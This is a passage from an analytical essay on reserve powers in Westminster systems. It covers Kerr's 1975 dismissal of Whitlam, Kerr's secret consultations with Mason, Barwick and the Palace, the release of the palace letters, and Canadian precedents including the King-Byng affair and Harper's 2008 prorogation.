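Labor may have had a second chance to hold up the bills. The Senate returned them to the House, where Labor still had its majority, and they did not reach Kerr until 3.50 p.m. The House's official record shows no attempt to hold them there.

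### Kerr's argument

Kerr published his reasons the same day, in a four-page statement that the National Archives of Australia reproduces. He wrote that the Senate undoubtedly has the power to refuse supply, and that a prime minister who cannot get supply must resign or advise a general election. If the prime minister refuses to do either, Kerr argued, the governor-general has the authority "and indeed the duty" to dismiss him. A British government needs only the House of Commons to grant supply, while an Australian government needs both houses, but Kerr thought a prime minister who failed to get it had the same duty to resign or advise an election in both countries.

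Kerr also explained why he rejected the alternatives. He thought a half-Senate election held without supply offered no clear prospect of ending the deadlock, and that the government's proposals for financing its staff and suppliers in the meantime were not a satisfactory substitute for supply. He also considered section 57 too slow. Twomey agrees, estimating that using it would have delayed an election until at least February or March. She points to Victoria in the 1870s, when the upper house refused supply. Public servants and judges lost their jobs, courts closed and there was a run on the banks.

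Whether the dismissal was justified depends on whether a prime minister must resign or call an election when only the upper house refuses supply. This duty is undisputed when the lower house refuses, because refusing supply is one way of withdrawing confidence. Kerr extended the rule to the Senate, but no clause of the constitution requires it. He argued that the Senate could block the budget because the constitution "must prevail over any convention", yet he relied on a convention to argue that Whitlam then had to resign or call an election. He was entitled to use both, since Australia's system combines them, but then he could not so quickly dismiss the convention against the Senate blocking supply.

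Paul Kelly, a journalist who has written several books on the crisis, accepted that a government cannot stay in office once the money for ordinary services has run out. But he denied that a government loses parliament's confidence merely because the Senate defers its budget. He thought the Senate could test the government's endurance, and that Kerr should have waited to see whether the deadlock would last until the money was about to run out. This seems the better reading because it preserves the Senate's power and still lets the governor-general act if neither side gives way.

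### The confidence of the House

Whitlam's supporters considered his majority decisive, since Kerr had replaced a prime minister who had the House's support with one who did not. Fraser (1975), in *Press Statement*, answered calls for his resignation by saying he had known he lacked a majority and had therefore recommended an election immediately. Twomey thinks Fraser broke no convention, because obtaining a dissolution was enough.

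Kerr did not have to grant Fraser an election. In Victoria in 1952, the upper house blocked supply and the governor forced the premier to resign. The new premier got supply passed but then lost a confidence vote in the lower house. The governor forced him out too and restored the old premier, on condition that he hold an immediate election. On the afternoon of 11 November, Sir Maurice Byers, the solicitor-general (the government's senior legal adviser below the attorney-general), told Kerr through an official that he could go ahead despite the House's vote, and apparently nobody mentioned the Victorian case.

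The 1952 case supports Kerr as well as his critics, since a governor removed a premier because the upper house had refused supply. Twomey counts at least nine occasions when Victorian politicians blocked supply to force an election. The 1945 case, which she describes at most length, helps Kerr less because it was the lower house that refused supply.

The House's vote was a good reason for Kerr to let Scholes in and hear him, but it did not oblige Kerr to reverse the dismissal at 3.15. The Senate had released the money only because Fraser was going to call an election, so restoring Whitlam unconditionally would have tricked the opposition out of its leverage. If Kerr had demanded an election in return, as in Victoria, he would have been asking for something Whitlam had told him he would never agree to.

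### The law officers' opinion

On 16 October Robert Ellicott, an opposition MP, issued a legal opinion that Kerr could dismiss Whitlam and should do so if Whitlam could not explain how he would obtain supply. According to Surf Wiki, Kerr asked the government for a written answer, and Byers drafted one. The attorney-general, Kep Enderby, took it to Kerr on 6 November. Enderby crossed out Byers's signature, wrote "draft" on the document, and said that he had not read it carefully and that it did not necessarily reflect his views.

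Byers accepted in this opinion that Kerr had the power to dismiss the government but argued that he had no duty to use it, and he took the same view in another opinion in 1983. Twomey makes this point in her Bar News lecture to correct the common description of the earlier opinion as advice that Kerr had no such power. Byers thought that section 57 was the proper remedy for a blocked budget. Twomey finds his research thin because he stressed how rare dismissals were, citing Britain's last one in 1783 and some Canadian cases, but left out the recent Victorian ones.

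Kerr already distrusted the government's lawyers. In 1974 he had suspected that one of the bills behind the double dissolution did not meet the conditions of section 57. Murphy and Byers told him he could not question it, but the High Court later held that the bill had not met those conditions. In 1975 Kerr turned instead to the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, who supported him.

The draft opinion therefore does not show that Kerr acted unlawfully, but it does count against his claim that the constitution left him no choice. If Byers and Twomey are right, Kerr had a discretion and was responsible for how he used it, including when he acted and what he told Whitlam beforehand.

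### Timing and warning

The government still had money on 11 November. Kerr could have waited at least several days before anyone went unpaid, and polls suggested that the public was turning against the opposition's tactics. His defenders can argue that waiting would have made the election too late. Australia voted 32 days after the dismissal, so the same interval from 30 November would have put the election on New Year's Day, and an earlier government had called January and February impracticable for elections. But a later election need not have meant weeks without supply. In 1974 the opposition passed supply as soon as Whitlam agreed to an election, and its offer of 3 November 1975 would have allowed a vote as late as the following May. Kerr wrote that there was no likelihood of a compromise. He was probably right that Whitlam would not compromise, since Whitlam had rejected an election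 on any date that Fraser proposed, but he was less clearly right about the opposition.

Kerr gave Whitlam no warning. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on the British constitution, wrote that the monarch has "the right to be consulted, the right to encourage, the right to warn", which Parliament of Australia's *Powers and functions of the Governor-General* quotes as the classic statement of those rights. Game had at least warned Lang before dismissing him. Kerr wrote in his letter that Whitlam had "persisted" in refusing an election, but he must have prepared the letter before the meeting, and by the museum's account he handed it over before Whitlam could present his advice.

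Kerr later said he had kept silent for fear that Whitlam would ask the Queen to remove him first. In Kerr's defence, Twomey points out that earlier in 1975 Whitlam had advised him to dismiss two ministers, Clyde Cameron and Jim Cairns, without the hearing both had asked for. That makes it awkward for Whitlam to complain about Kerr's silence, but a minister holds office at the prime minister's choice, whereas a prime minister holds it because the House supports him, and Kerr was overriding the House.

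Whitlam had told Kerr that the only way to get an election was to dismiss him, but he did not know that Kerr was ready to do it. A plain warning would have let Whitlam choose between calling an election as prime minister and fighting one from opposition. Fraser made the same point three days later, saying that Whitlam would have faced the voters as prime minister if he had called the election. The failure to warn Whitlam is the most serious fault in what Kerr did. Kerr had the legal power to dismiss him and a reasonable case for using it if the money was about to run out, but he used it early and without giving Whitlam a chance to avoid it.

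### Did the election settle it?

On 13 December the coalition won majorities in both houses, including a 55-seat majority in the House, the largest in Australian history. The result ended the deadlock, which supports an election as the remedy, but it is much weaker evidence for the dismissal. Evatt objected to treating Stevens's victory as proof that Game was right, and his objection applies here too, since Fraser and Kerr chose the date.

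Whitlam (1975) invited voters to judge the dismissal and said in his campaign speech that the survival of parliamentary democracy depended on their answer. The coalition campaigned mainly on the economy. Voters who thought Kerr had behaved badly could still want Fraser to govern, and they had only one vote to express both opinions. If Kerr had warned Whitlam and Whitlam had called the election himself, Labor might well have lost anyway, but its supporters could not have blamed the governor-general.

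## Whom did John Kerr consult in secret before the dismissal?

Kerr gave Whitlam no warning that he might dismiss him, but he told several other people. Two of the seven High Court judges, Sir Anthony Mason and the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, knew of his decision before Whitlam did. Kerr had also discussed the crisis with Prince Charles, now King Charles III, and reported on it in frequent letters to Sir Martin Charteris, the Queen's private secretary. The public learned of Barwick's part within days, but of Mason's only in 2012. The letters stayed closed until 2020, when a historian won a court case to open them.

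| When (1975) | Who | What Kerr told them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Mason | He wanted law academics to brief him privately on his powers | Kerr's papers |
| August | Mason | He might have to dismiss Whitlam and appoint Fraser | Mason's 2012 statement |
| 15 September | Prince Charles | He was considering dismissal and feared recall | Kerr's 1980 journal |
| Up to 6 November | Charteris and the Queen | The course of the crisis and the options, but no decision | Letters |
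| 9 November | Mason | He had decided to dismiss Whitlam | Mason's 2012 statement |
| 10 November | Barwick | He had decided, and wanted written advice | Letters |
| Morning of 11 November | Fraser | The conditions for becoming caretaker | Fraser's account, which Kerr disputed |
| About 1 p.m. that day | Whitlam | He was no longer prime minister | Letters |

### Mason and Barwick

Mason was a close friend of Kerr's and had sat on the High Court since 1972. Jenny Hocking, a historian and Whitlam's biographer, found Kerr's record of his talks with Mason among Kerr's papers in the National Archives. In *Anthony Mason's legacy* (2026), she describes how Kerr approached Mason, who was also a pro-chancellor of the Australian National University, about bringing together senior law academics to advise Kerr without Whitlam's knowledge. Mason helped set up these "tutorials", then withdrew because they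 covered matters that might come before his court. He kept talking to Kerr privately, and Kerr wrote that their conversations were "fortifying me for the action I was to take".

Mason answered with a statement, which Farnsworth's *Mason Disputes Details But Largely Confirms Kerr's Account Of Their Discussions* (2012) prints in full. He dated his first talk with Kerr about the reserve powers to August 1975, two months before the Senate blocked the budget. Kerr already had in mind the plan he later carried out. Mason said he told Kerr that fairness required offering Whitlam an election first, and that Whitlam would be better off fighting it as prime minister.

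On Sunday 9 November Kerr asked Mason to meet him at a house in North Sydney, because Whitlam was staying next door to Kerr's official residence in the city and Kerr did not want him to know about the meeting. Kerr said he had decided to dismiss Whitlam. An election before Christmas would have to be held on 13 December, so he needed to give instructions by Wednesday. Mason read the law officers' draft opinion and said he disagreed with it, but he would not put this in writing without consulting Barwick. Kerr said he would ask Barwick instead.

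Kerr, Mason and their wives had dinner that evening. Kerr said he would simply hand Whitlam a letter. Mason replied that Kerr should first offer Whitlam the choice of a general election, and Kerr said "I know that". Mason warned that people might otherwise call Kerr deceptive. Kerr made no comment, but asked Mason to draft the letter of dismissal. Mason delivered a draft of about three sentences the next morning, but Kerr used a different text.

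Only Mason's word supports the claim that he urged a warning, and Hocking points out that Kerr's record doesn't mention it. Neither man was a neutral witness. Kerr wanted Mason's role to come out after his own death, according to the Newcastle Herald, and Mason was defending his reputation 37 years after the event. But the undisputed facts are awkward for Mason. By his own account, he told Kerr that he was relieved, and he drafted the letter after Kerr had ignored his advice. His claim that he did not encourage Kerr is true only in the narrow sense that Kerr announced the decision first. His conclusion that Kerr failed in a duty to warn Whitlam carries more weight, because he defended everything else Kerr did.

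Barwick had been a minister in Menzies's Liberal government, and Whitlam had told Kerr not to consult him. Barwick came to Kerr's Sydney residence on 10 November and then set out his advice in a letter supporting the argument that Kerr published on 11 November. He showed the letter to Mason, who said it was OK. Kerr told the Palace the next day, in *Letter from Sir John Kerr*, that he had consulted Barwick "although I had already made up my mind". Barwick's letter therefore gave Kerr legal backing but did not change his decision.

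When Mason warned that people would criticise Kerr for defying Whitlam's instruction, Kerr answered that Barwick's visit would appear in the published notices of his engagements, and that this was notice enough. This was a poor answer, since the notices would not have told Whitlam what the visit was about. If anyone had challenged the dismissal in the High Court, two of its judges would already have taken a side, though Mason wrote that he had thought such a case unlikely. Mason advised Kerr again on the afternoon of 11 November, when Kerr rang him about the House's vote of no confidence in Fraser. Mason called the vote irrelevant, because Kerr had appointed Fraser only as a caretaker to hold an election.

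### How the palace letters became public

Kerr exchanged 212 letters with the Queen and her private office between August 1974 and December 1977, according to the National Archives of Australia's *Kerr Palace Letters*. The letters and their attachments, including newspaper cuttings, fill about 1,200 pages. Charteris wrote most of the replies and passed Kerr's letters to the Queen. Kerr's official secretary, David Smith, deposited the collection with the archives in August 1978.

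The archives classed the letters as Kerr's personal papers. That put them outside the Archives Act, which opens government records to the public after a set period. On the Queen's instructions, they were to stay closed until 2027, and even then her private secretary would advise on access. Hocking also could not appeal to the tribunal that normally reviews the archives' refusals, because the tribunal could consider only government records.

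In 2016 Hocking went to the Federal Court instead, with lawyers who worked for free, including Whitlam's son Antony. Before the final hearing, Twomey (2020) explained in *Hocking v Director-General of the National Archives of Australia* that the case depended on whether the letters belonged to the Commonwealth or to the former governor-general. Hocking lost before a single judge in March 2018 and again on appeal, by two judges to one, in February 2019. On 29 May 2020 the High Court of Australia ruled in her favour by six to one in *Hocking v Director-General of the National Archives of Australia* (2020). It declared the letters to be Commonwealth records and ordered the archives to reconsider her request. The archives released all of them on 14 July. Hocking (2021) recounts in *The Palace letters case* that the archives had spent almost $2 million on the case.

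### Did the Palace encourage Kerr?

Kerr met Prince Charles on 15 September 1975 in Port Moresby, during Papua New Guinea's independence celebrations. In his 1980 journal, Kerr recalled telling the prince that he was considering having to dismiss the government and feared that Whitlam would have him recalled. Charles reported the conversation to the Queen and Charteris. Charteris wrote to Kerr on 2 October, in *Letter from the Palace*, that the Queen would take a request to remove him "most unkindly". He added that in the end she would have "no option" but to follow her prime minister's advice.

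On 4 November Charteris returned to the reserve powers, telling Kerr that they existed, that they influenced politicians even when unused, and that a governor-general should use them only "at the very end", when there was no other course. The next day he answered Kerr's worry about the effect on the Crown, saying that if Kerr did what the constitution dictated, he could do the monarchy no "avoidable harm" and would probably do it good. On 11 November Kerr wrote that he had acted "without informing the Palace in advance" because the responsibility was his and it was better for the Queen not to know. Charteris replied on 17 November that Kerr had acted with perfect constitutional propriety in not telling her.

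Hocking reads these letters as evidence that the Palace knew of Kerr's intentions and encouraged him. Twomey (2020), in *Myths of the palace plot to sack Whitlam debunked*, reads them as the routine correspondence of a governor-general in a crisis and thinks the Palace was, if anything, urging restraint.

The letters support Hocking's claim that the Palace knew dismissal was possible, but by then the possibility was public. Twomey cites press articles discussing it from July onwards, and Whitlam himself told Kerr in Port Moresby that if Kerr dismissed him, Fraser would not be able to get supply either.

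No letter that either scholar cites shows that the Palace knew Kerr had decided to act, or when he would. On 6 November he reported only that a decision might have to be made that month, according to the National Archives of Australia's summary of the letters, *AA1984/609, Part 2* (2020). The dismissal surprised British officials, according to The Conversation's *Archive records shed new light on UK role in Whitlam's dismissal*. They had briefly considered asking Charteris to approach Kerr and head off any attempt to involve the Queen, but dropped the idea because it might offend Kerr and make Whitlam suspicious.

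The evidence of encouragement is thinner than Hocking suggests. She emphasises a handwritten postscript, from about seven weeks before the dismissal, in which Charteris mentioned the Canadian scholar Forsey. As Charteris recalled it, Forsey's principle was that it is always proper to grant a dissolution when supply is refused. Hocking takes this as a hint that Kerr could force an election. Twomey replies that a governor-general grants a dissolution when a prime minister asks for one, so Charteris was saying that Kerr should agree if Whitlam asked. Twomey's reading is the natural one. In her 2021 article Hocking also quotes the Queen's "most unkindly" as evidence of support for Kerr, but she omits the rest of the passage, in which Charteris told Kerr that the Queen would have to remove him.

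Kerr once referred in a note to "Charteris' advice to me on dismissal". Hocking, in *Why my battle for access to the 'Palace letters' should matter*, took this as a sign that the Palace was closely involved. But the phrase fits the letter of 2 October at least as well, and that letter is about Kerr's own dismissal.

Her case is stronger on the November letters. The journalist Mike Steketee (2020), in *I think you are playing the 'Vice-Regal' hand with skill and wisdom*, accepts that Charteris may have been right about the law, but objects that he took sides on 4 November, because Whitlam held that the powers no longer existed or were a dead letter. The timing supports this objection. Kerr did not receive the law officers' draft until 6 November, and in it the solicitor-general expressed grave doubt that a governor-general could still force a dissolution. Charteris, who was not a lawyer, had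 already told Kerr that this power existed, and Whitlam had no chance to reply.

The letter of 5 November is harder to treat as routine. Twomey says that any sensible person would have told Kerr to do what the constitution dictates, and Charteris did not say that it dictated a dismissal. But Kerr had been worried about damaging the monarchy, and Charteris, the Queen's secretary, told him that he would probably help it, which removed a reason to hold back. The letter may have come too late to matter, because mail between Canberra and London could take several days and Kerr may not have read it by 9 November, when he told Mason that he had decided.

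Sir William Heseltine, then the Queen's assistant private secretary, later said that the London office thought Kerr had acted "too precipitously", according to the Australian Monarchist League's *Sir William Heseltine Interviewed*. Charteris expressed no such disapproval in his replies at the time, and was "delighted" to hear that Menzies had praised Kerr. When the letters came out, the Palace stated that neither the Queen nor her household had played any part in Kerr's decision. This slightly overstates the case, given the reassurance of 5 November, but nothing in the letters supports the idea of a royal plan to remove Whitlam.

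### The notes of Jules Léger

In October 2025, Hocking published new evidence from the papers of Jules Léger, Canada's governor-general at the time of the dismissal. *Whitlam dismissal secrets unearthed from the archives of the Canadian governor-general*, in Pearls and Irritations, describes Léger's notes of two meetings with Kerr and one with the Queen. At Kerr's second meeting with Léger, in Ottawa in 1979, Kerr told him that the Queen and Charteris had both approved of the position he had taken.

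Hocking calls this the first indication from Kerr himself of the Queen's approval. It is hearsay, because Léger was recording what Kerr said about the Queen's opinion, and it dates from more than three years after the event. Léger also noticed that Kerr had become defensive and less sure of himself, which gave Kerr a motive to claim royal support. The claim may still be true, since Charteris had praised Kerr warmly after the dismissal. But later approval doesn't show that the Queen encouraged him beforehand.

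Léger's best-known remark comes from his note of their first meeting, in London in 1977. He thought a governor-general could intervene in politics only once and must then leave, like a bee that stings and dies. Charteris replied that the Queen had been very interested to read it.

Kerr did not leave office at once. In November 1975 he asked the Palace whether he should resign if Whitlam won the election. Charteris advised him against any statement about resignation during the campaign, and thought that resigning would look like an admission that he had acted wrongly. By 1977 the Palace had changed its mind, which Hocking blames on Kerr's public drunkenness. The Queen told Léger that the Palace had intervened to persuade Kerr to go. This is stronger evidence than Kerr's claim of royal approval, because the Queen was describing her own office's actions. Kerr's resignation was announced on 14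 July 1977. Five days later he wrote contentedly to Charteris about the office, secretary and transport he would have in London, according to *Kerr's Retirement in London (Palace Letters)* (1977).

More evidence may emerge. Hocking wrote in 2025 that more than a thousand files on the dismissal were still closed at the National Archives, and that Scribe would publish her new book about the dismissal in 2026.

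### Kerr's fear of recall

Kerr had feared losing his post since the winter of 1975. Mason recalled that soon after their August conversation, Kerr told him about a talk with Geoffrey Yeend, a senior official in the prime minister's department. Yeend had asked what would happen if Kerr considered acting himself, and said, "There could be a race to the palace". Kerr noted that the remark "shattered" him. In October Whitlam made the same joke in front of guests at a state banquet.

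That month Whitlam also showed he was willing to go to the Queen. Sir Colin Hannah, the governor of Queensland, held a standing commission to act for Kerr when he was abroad, and had spoken publicly of the government's "fumbling ineptitude". Whitlam advised the Queen to withdraw the commission, and she did. Two government departments had advised him against this, according to an article in The Conversation.

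Kerr could dismiss Whitlam by signing a letter, but Whitlam could remove Kerr only by advising the Queen, who would take some time to act. In *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*, Kerr explained to Charteris why he had not warned Whitlam. He wrote that if he had given Whitlam twenty-four hours to agree to an election, Whitlam might have used the time to demand Kerr's recall. The Queen would then have been caught between two men trying to dismiss each other, or a new governor-general would have faced the same stubborn prime minister. If she had delayed, Kerr thought, he would have been left "impotent".

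The danger that Whitlam would have Kerr removed was real, but Kerr exaggerated it. Twomey explains that the Queen's practice was to insist on formal written advice, ask questions and seek the governor-general's response, which usually gave the country time to settle the matter itself. Kerr would have kept his office and all his powers during this process. Twomey notes that in Tuvalu, a governor-general dismissed a prime minister who had asked the Queen to remove him, and the Queen left the dispute to Tuvalu's courts and parliament. Trying to sack Kerr, the umpire in the crisis, would also have hurt Whitlam politically.

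Kerr could have warned Whitlam without giving him twenty-four hours to respond. He could have followed Mason's advice at the one o'clock meeting, offering Whitlam a general election and waiting for an answer with the signed letter in front of him. It was about two in the morning in London, so if Whitlam had refused or asked for time, Kerr could have handed him the letter before anyone woke the Queen. By Kerr's account, Whitlam first responded to the dismissal by saying he must contact the Palace, and Kerr replied that it was too late. Kerr could have given the same reply a few minutes after a warning.

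It was up to Kerr to warn Whitlam. Twomey rightly argues that if the Queen had done so herself, as some critics think she should have, she would have broken her governor-general's confidence and interfered in Australian politics.

Kerr's silence also kept the reserve powers from serving their main use. Charteris had written that their value lay in how they affected people's behaviour without being used. They could affect Whitlam only if he believed that Kerr might act, and Kerr knew that Whitlam did not believe this. Kerr told Charteris that Whitlam had made a "fundamental mistake" in thinking that Kerr would always follow advice. When Whitlam raised the possibility that Kerr might "do a Sir Philip Game", Kerr made no comment.

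At their last talk before the dismissal, Fraser told Kerr that if Kerr did not act, Fraser would have to say publicly that this failure had gravely damaged the Crown's powers. Kerr took this as partly a threat. Hocking reported in HuffPost that Withers, the coalition's Senate leader, said in an interview released after his death that Kerr and Fraser were in secret telephone contact in the week before the dismissal. Kerr and Fraser both denied this for decades. If Withers was right, Kerr was giving the opposition a reason to hold out while letting Whitlam believe that he was safe.

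Steketee argues that the two sides could have settled the matter themselves, because by 11 November some Liberal backbenchers were ready to give in and pass the budget. Whitlam's refusals to call an election do not prove a settlement was impossible, because he had never faced a choice between calling one and losing office immediately.

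## When can a governor-general refuse an election or a suspension of parliament?

Kerr dismissed a prime minister who would not ask for an election. A governor-general can also face a prime minister who asks for an election or a prorogation because the house is about to turn against the government. The governor-general nearly always agrees, but Lord Byng refused a Canadian prime minister an election in 1926. Scholars still argue over whether Michaëlle Jean should have refused a prorogation in Canada in 2008. Judges have since begun to rule on prorogations, in Britain in 2019 and in Canada in 2025.

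### The King-Byng affair

Canada's election of 29 October 1925 left no party with a majority in the 245-seat House of Commons. Arthur Meighen's Conservatives won 116 seats, and the governing Liberals, under William Lyon Mackenzie King, won 101. King stayed in office with the support of the Progressives, a farmers' party with 22 seats, although the governor-general, Lord Byng, had suggested that he resign. Byng later said he had also told King not to ask for a dissolution until Meighen had had a chance to govern. He believed King had agreed, but King denied this.

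A few months later it emerged that an official King had appointed to the customs department had taken bribes. A parliamentary committee found widespread fraud in the department but did not specifically criticise the government. The Conservatives moved to add a censure to the committee's report, which would have forced King out. King's supporters tried to remove the censure and lost the vote, then lost again when the House overruled the Speaker to allow a similar amendment. King obtained an adjournment and went to Byng on 26 June 1926, before the House could vote on the censure itself.

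Byng was inclined to refuse an election because he thought the largest party should first have a chance to govern. He and King argued for two days. King twice asked him to consult the British government, and Byng answered that Canada should settle the matter itself. On 28 June King presented the formal order for a dissolution. Byng declined to sign it, and King resigned.

Meighen accepted Byng's invitation to form a government. A member of parliament who became a minister then had to give up the seat and win it again in a by-election. Meighen could not spare the votes, so he appointed acting ministers, who were exempt. The Liberals and Progressives said this broke the spirit of the rule. Twomey recounts that Meighen's government survived several votes on confidence issues and then lost by a single vote early on 2 July. A Progressive member had voted against it despite a pairing agreement,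 under which two opponents both abstain. He said he had dozed off and voted before he remembered the agreement.

Meighen could have called this a technical defeat and carried on, but he wanted an election, and Byng granted him one. On 14 September the Liberals won the most seats, just short of a majority, and Meighen lost his own seat. King returned as prime minister.

### Was Byng right?

King asked to dissolve a House elected only eight months earlier, just as it was about to judge his government. Forsey, the Canadian scholar who defended the reserve powers, called the request "utterly unprecedented" and compared it to letting a prisoner discharge the jury that was trying him. In a 1943 book he argued that if prime ministers could always have an election on request, every opposition would be "gagged and bound".

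Forsey's chief opponent was the political scientist R. MacGregor Dawson, according to Parliamentum's *Dawson and Forsey Clash on the Prorogation of 2008* (2012). King's supporters held that custom obliged Byng to grant the request for an election. They could point out that the House had not yet passed the censure, so King was still a prime minister whose advice counted, and that Byng had refused an election for a government that lasted only days.

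Sir Michael Hardie Boys, then governor-general of New Zealand, made a different criticism in 1997. He thought Byng's error came after Meighen's defeat, when Byng should have reappointed King and granted him the dissolution. Twomey agrees that this would have been better. Byng granted the Conservative Meighen a dissolution on 2 July, four days after refusing one to the Liberal King, which looked partisan whatever his motives.

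Forsey and Hardie Boys can both be right, because they were judging different decisions. On 28 June Meighen had the Progressives' support, and Byng had good reason to let the House show whether it would back him. Once the House had refused, Byng no longer had a reason to deny King the election. In 1952 Victoria's governor restored a premier on condition of an immediate election. To do the same for King, Byng would first have had to persuade Meighen to resign. That might have been difficult, but Byng had already shown that he could refuse a prime minister.

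King's request for British advice surprised Byng, because King was a nationalist. Leo Amery, the responsible minister in London, privately told Byng that he would have declined to give instructions. Once back in office, King used an imperial conference to have the governor-general's role redefined, so that the holder would represent the monarch personally and no longer the British government.

### Tests for refusing an election

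Britain's best-known statement of the rules is a letter to a newspaper. The election of February 1950 left the Labour government with a very small majority, and people wondered what George VI should do if it asked for another election. His private secretary, Sir Alan Lascelles, wrote to The Times under the name "Senex". He said that a prime minister may ask for a dissolution but not demand one, and that no wise monarch would refuse unless three conditions held:

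- parliament was still "vital, viable, and capable of doing its job";
- an election would harm the national economy;
- the monarch could be confident that somebody else would be able to form a government and keep a majority for a fair length of time.

Lascelles thought a refusal in South Africa in 1939 had met all these conditions. Byng's refusal had appeared to meet them, he wrote, but the expected majority "proved illusory". The historian Peter Hennessy reported in 1994 that British officials had dropped the economic condition from their internal guidance. The change was sensible, since judging the economy is a minister's job and a monarch who did it would be taking a side. The Lascelles Principles fell out of use in 2011, when a law on fixed parliamentary terms took away the monarch's power to dissolve parliament. Most people assume they revived when parliament repealed that law in 2022.

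Governors-general have also considered how recently the last election was held. Adrienne Clarkson, Canada's governor-general when the country had a minority government in 2004, thought it would be irresponsible to allow an election within six months of the last one, but that she would probably agree to one after that. Twomey finds from the precedents that a refusal is most likely in the first six to nine months after an election. King asked after eight months, past Clarkson's limit but within Twomey's range. The reason for both limits is that a newly elected parliament should have a reasonable chance to work, and a prime minister should not be able to send voters back to the polls until they "get it right".

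A recent election gives a governor-general a reason to refuse another, but refusing is of little use unless somebody else can govern. Twomey considers a hypothetical from late 2016, when Malcolm Turnbull's government in Australia had a very thin majority. In it, the House passes a motion of no confidence because a few government members are absent, and Turnbull asks for an election only four months after the last one, which is far too early. But if the governor-general refused and Turnbull resigned, the opposition could not hold a majority once the missing members came back. Twomey concludes that the governor-general would have tried to persuade Turnbull to carry on, and would probably have granted the election if he insisted.

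A leader who is refused a suspension can resign, and if no one else can govern, the governor may have to give way. In 1911 two Labor members in New South Wales resigned their seats, and the state's Labor government lost its majority. William Holman, one of its leaders, asked for a prorogation until the by-elections. Sir William Cullen, the chief justice, who was standing in for the governor, refused. Holman resigned, expecting that the opposition leader would be unable to govern and that Cullen would not grant the opposition leader an election so soon after the last one. Both expectations proved correct, and Cullen had to take Holman back and grant the prorogation.

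A governor may also doubt whether a request comes from the government. In 1927 Jack Lang, in his first term as premier, asked the governor of New South Wales for what he called a "dissolution in secret", so that he could frighten his own cabinet into line. The governor replied that he would act only in public, and asked the full Executive Council, the body of ministers that formally advises him, to vote on the request. Only Lang, and possibly one other minister, voted for an election. The governor then encouraged Lang to resign and form a new ministry, on condition that he advise an election once new electoral rolls were ready.

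Twomey doubts that a governor would poll the ministers today, because the prime minister now chooses the election date. But a governor-general might still hesitate if the prime minister had plainly lost the governing party's support. She thinks the delay would usually be enough. When Queensland's premier, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, lost his party's support in 1987, his own side had already obtained a legal opinion that the governor should refuse him an election if he asked for one, but he never did.

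### Harper's prorogation in 2008

Stephen Harper's Conservatives won 143 of the 308 seats in Canada's election of 14 October 2008, twelve short of a majority, according to Heard's *The Governor General's Decision to Prorogue Parliament* (2009). In November the government published a fiscal update that offered little stimulus during a global downturn and proposed to end public subsidies to political parties. The update set off the crisis, according to a news report copied on the blog Democracy Astray (2012). The Liberals and the New Democratic Party agreed to form a coalition under the Liberal leader, Stéphane Dion. The Bloc Québécois, which wants Quebec to become independent, promised to support them, and together the three parties could outvote the Conservatives.

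On 4 December, just before a scheduled vote of no confidence in the House, Harper asked Jean to prorogue parliament. Their meeting took more than two and a half hours, according to a witness before a House of Commons committee (openparliament.ca). Jean told the Canadian Press that she had left Harper waiting for two hours because she wanted to take the time she needed (Panetta 2010, *GG breaks silence on prorogation*). The political scientist Peter Russell, who advised her, said that Harper first promised to bring the House back soon with a budget that could pass (*She was not a clerk*, Maclean's). Jean granted a prorogation of about seven weeks. The coalition soon collapsed, and Harper stayed in office.

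Russell suggested that she was partly motivated by worry about a Conservative backlash, but Peter Hogg, a leading constitutional lawyer who also advised her, did not believe this, according to the Maclean's article *What happened that day at Rideau*.

Desserud (2009), in *The Governor General, the Prime Minister and the Request to Prorogue*, argued that Jean had taken the only reasonable course. Her defenders stress that Harper had not lost a vote, that the House could vote on his government within weeks, and that a clash between the Crown and the prime minister during an economic crisis could have been very damaging. Heard (2008), in *The Governor General's Decision to Prorogue Parliament*, called the decision a dangerous precedent. He thought it undermined the freedom of newly elected members to decide who should govern, and that later prime ministers could use it to justify abuses of power.

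Hogg reportedly said that the coalition's quick collapse proved Jean right. The collapse is weak evidence for her decision, for the same reason that Stevens's election victory was weak evidence for Game's dismissal of Lang. The prorogation gave the coalition seven weeks to fall apart, and nobody can know whether it would have lasted in government.

Under the tests for refusing an election, Jean would also have had strong grounds to turn Harper down if the House had voted him out and he had then asked for a dissolution. The last election would have been less than two months earlier, and another government was ready to take over. Harper avoided that situation by having Parliament prorogued before the House could vote.

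Refusing Harper would only have let the House vote as planned, without putting Dion in power, though Jean had to consider that Harper might resign in protest, as King had done. Heard's argument is stronger in principle. But the promise of an early return and a budget limited the damage, because the government still had to face the House.

### Four schools of thought

In 2012 Johannes Wheeldon sent 34 Canadian constitutional scholars a survey on whether Jean could have refused Harper's request, and 25 completed it (Wheeldon 2014, *Constitutional Peace, Political Order, or Good Government*). Of the 24 who gave a view, 20 said that she could have. Ten of them chose the explanation that she could refuse until the House had met and shown whether it still had confidence in Harper. Five thought that a governor-general always keeps the right to refuse.

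Wheeldon sorted the scholars into four schools:

| School | Governor-general's discretion | The 2008 prorogation |
|---|---|---|
| Executive authority | Little or none. Voters should punish a prime minister who abuses the power | Did no harm, because Harper had not lost a vote |
| Constitutional peace | Exists, but only for protecting parliamentary democracy | Troubling, but a refusal would have been worse |
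| Political order | Wide. It includes judging whether another government would be politically viable | Mostly a proper use of Jean's judgement |
| Good government | Exists when confidence is in doubt, but only the House may decide who has it | Harmful. The vote should have gone ahead |

The good government school was the largest. Wheeldon objects to the constitutional peace school because, if a threatened crisis justifies granting a prorogation, prime ministers will threaten more crises. The political order school has a different weakness, since it lets an unelected official decide whether a coalition with a majority is acceptable.

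The survey is good evidence that most scholars who had studied the crisis thought Jean had a choice, but weaker evidence that she chose badly. Wheeldon reports that a majority, eleven to five, thought the prorogation had harmed responsible government. However, that count covers only the two most common answers, and eleven is fewer than half of the 25 who completed the survey. One respondent, although thinking at the time that granting the prorogation did no harm, later decided that Jean should have refused because Harper had gone on to mislead the public about whether coalitions were legitimate.

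Even Jean's defenders accept that some prorogations would be indefensible. In evidence on openparliament.ca, a witness before the Commons committee imagined a prime minister who faces defeat and asks to prorogue parliament until "I'm damned ready for it". The witness said the governor-general should refuse because the prorogation would undermine responsible government. Tuvalu's government came close to this scenario in 2012 and 2013, when it lost its majority and did not reconvene parliament.

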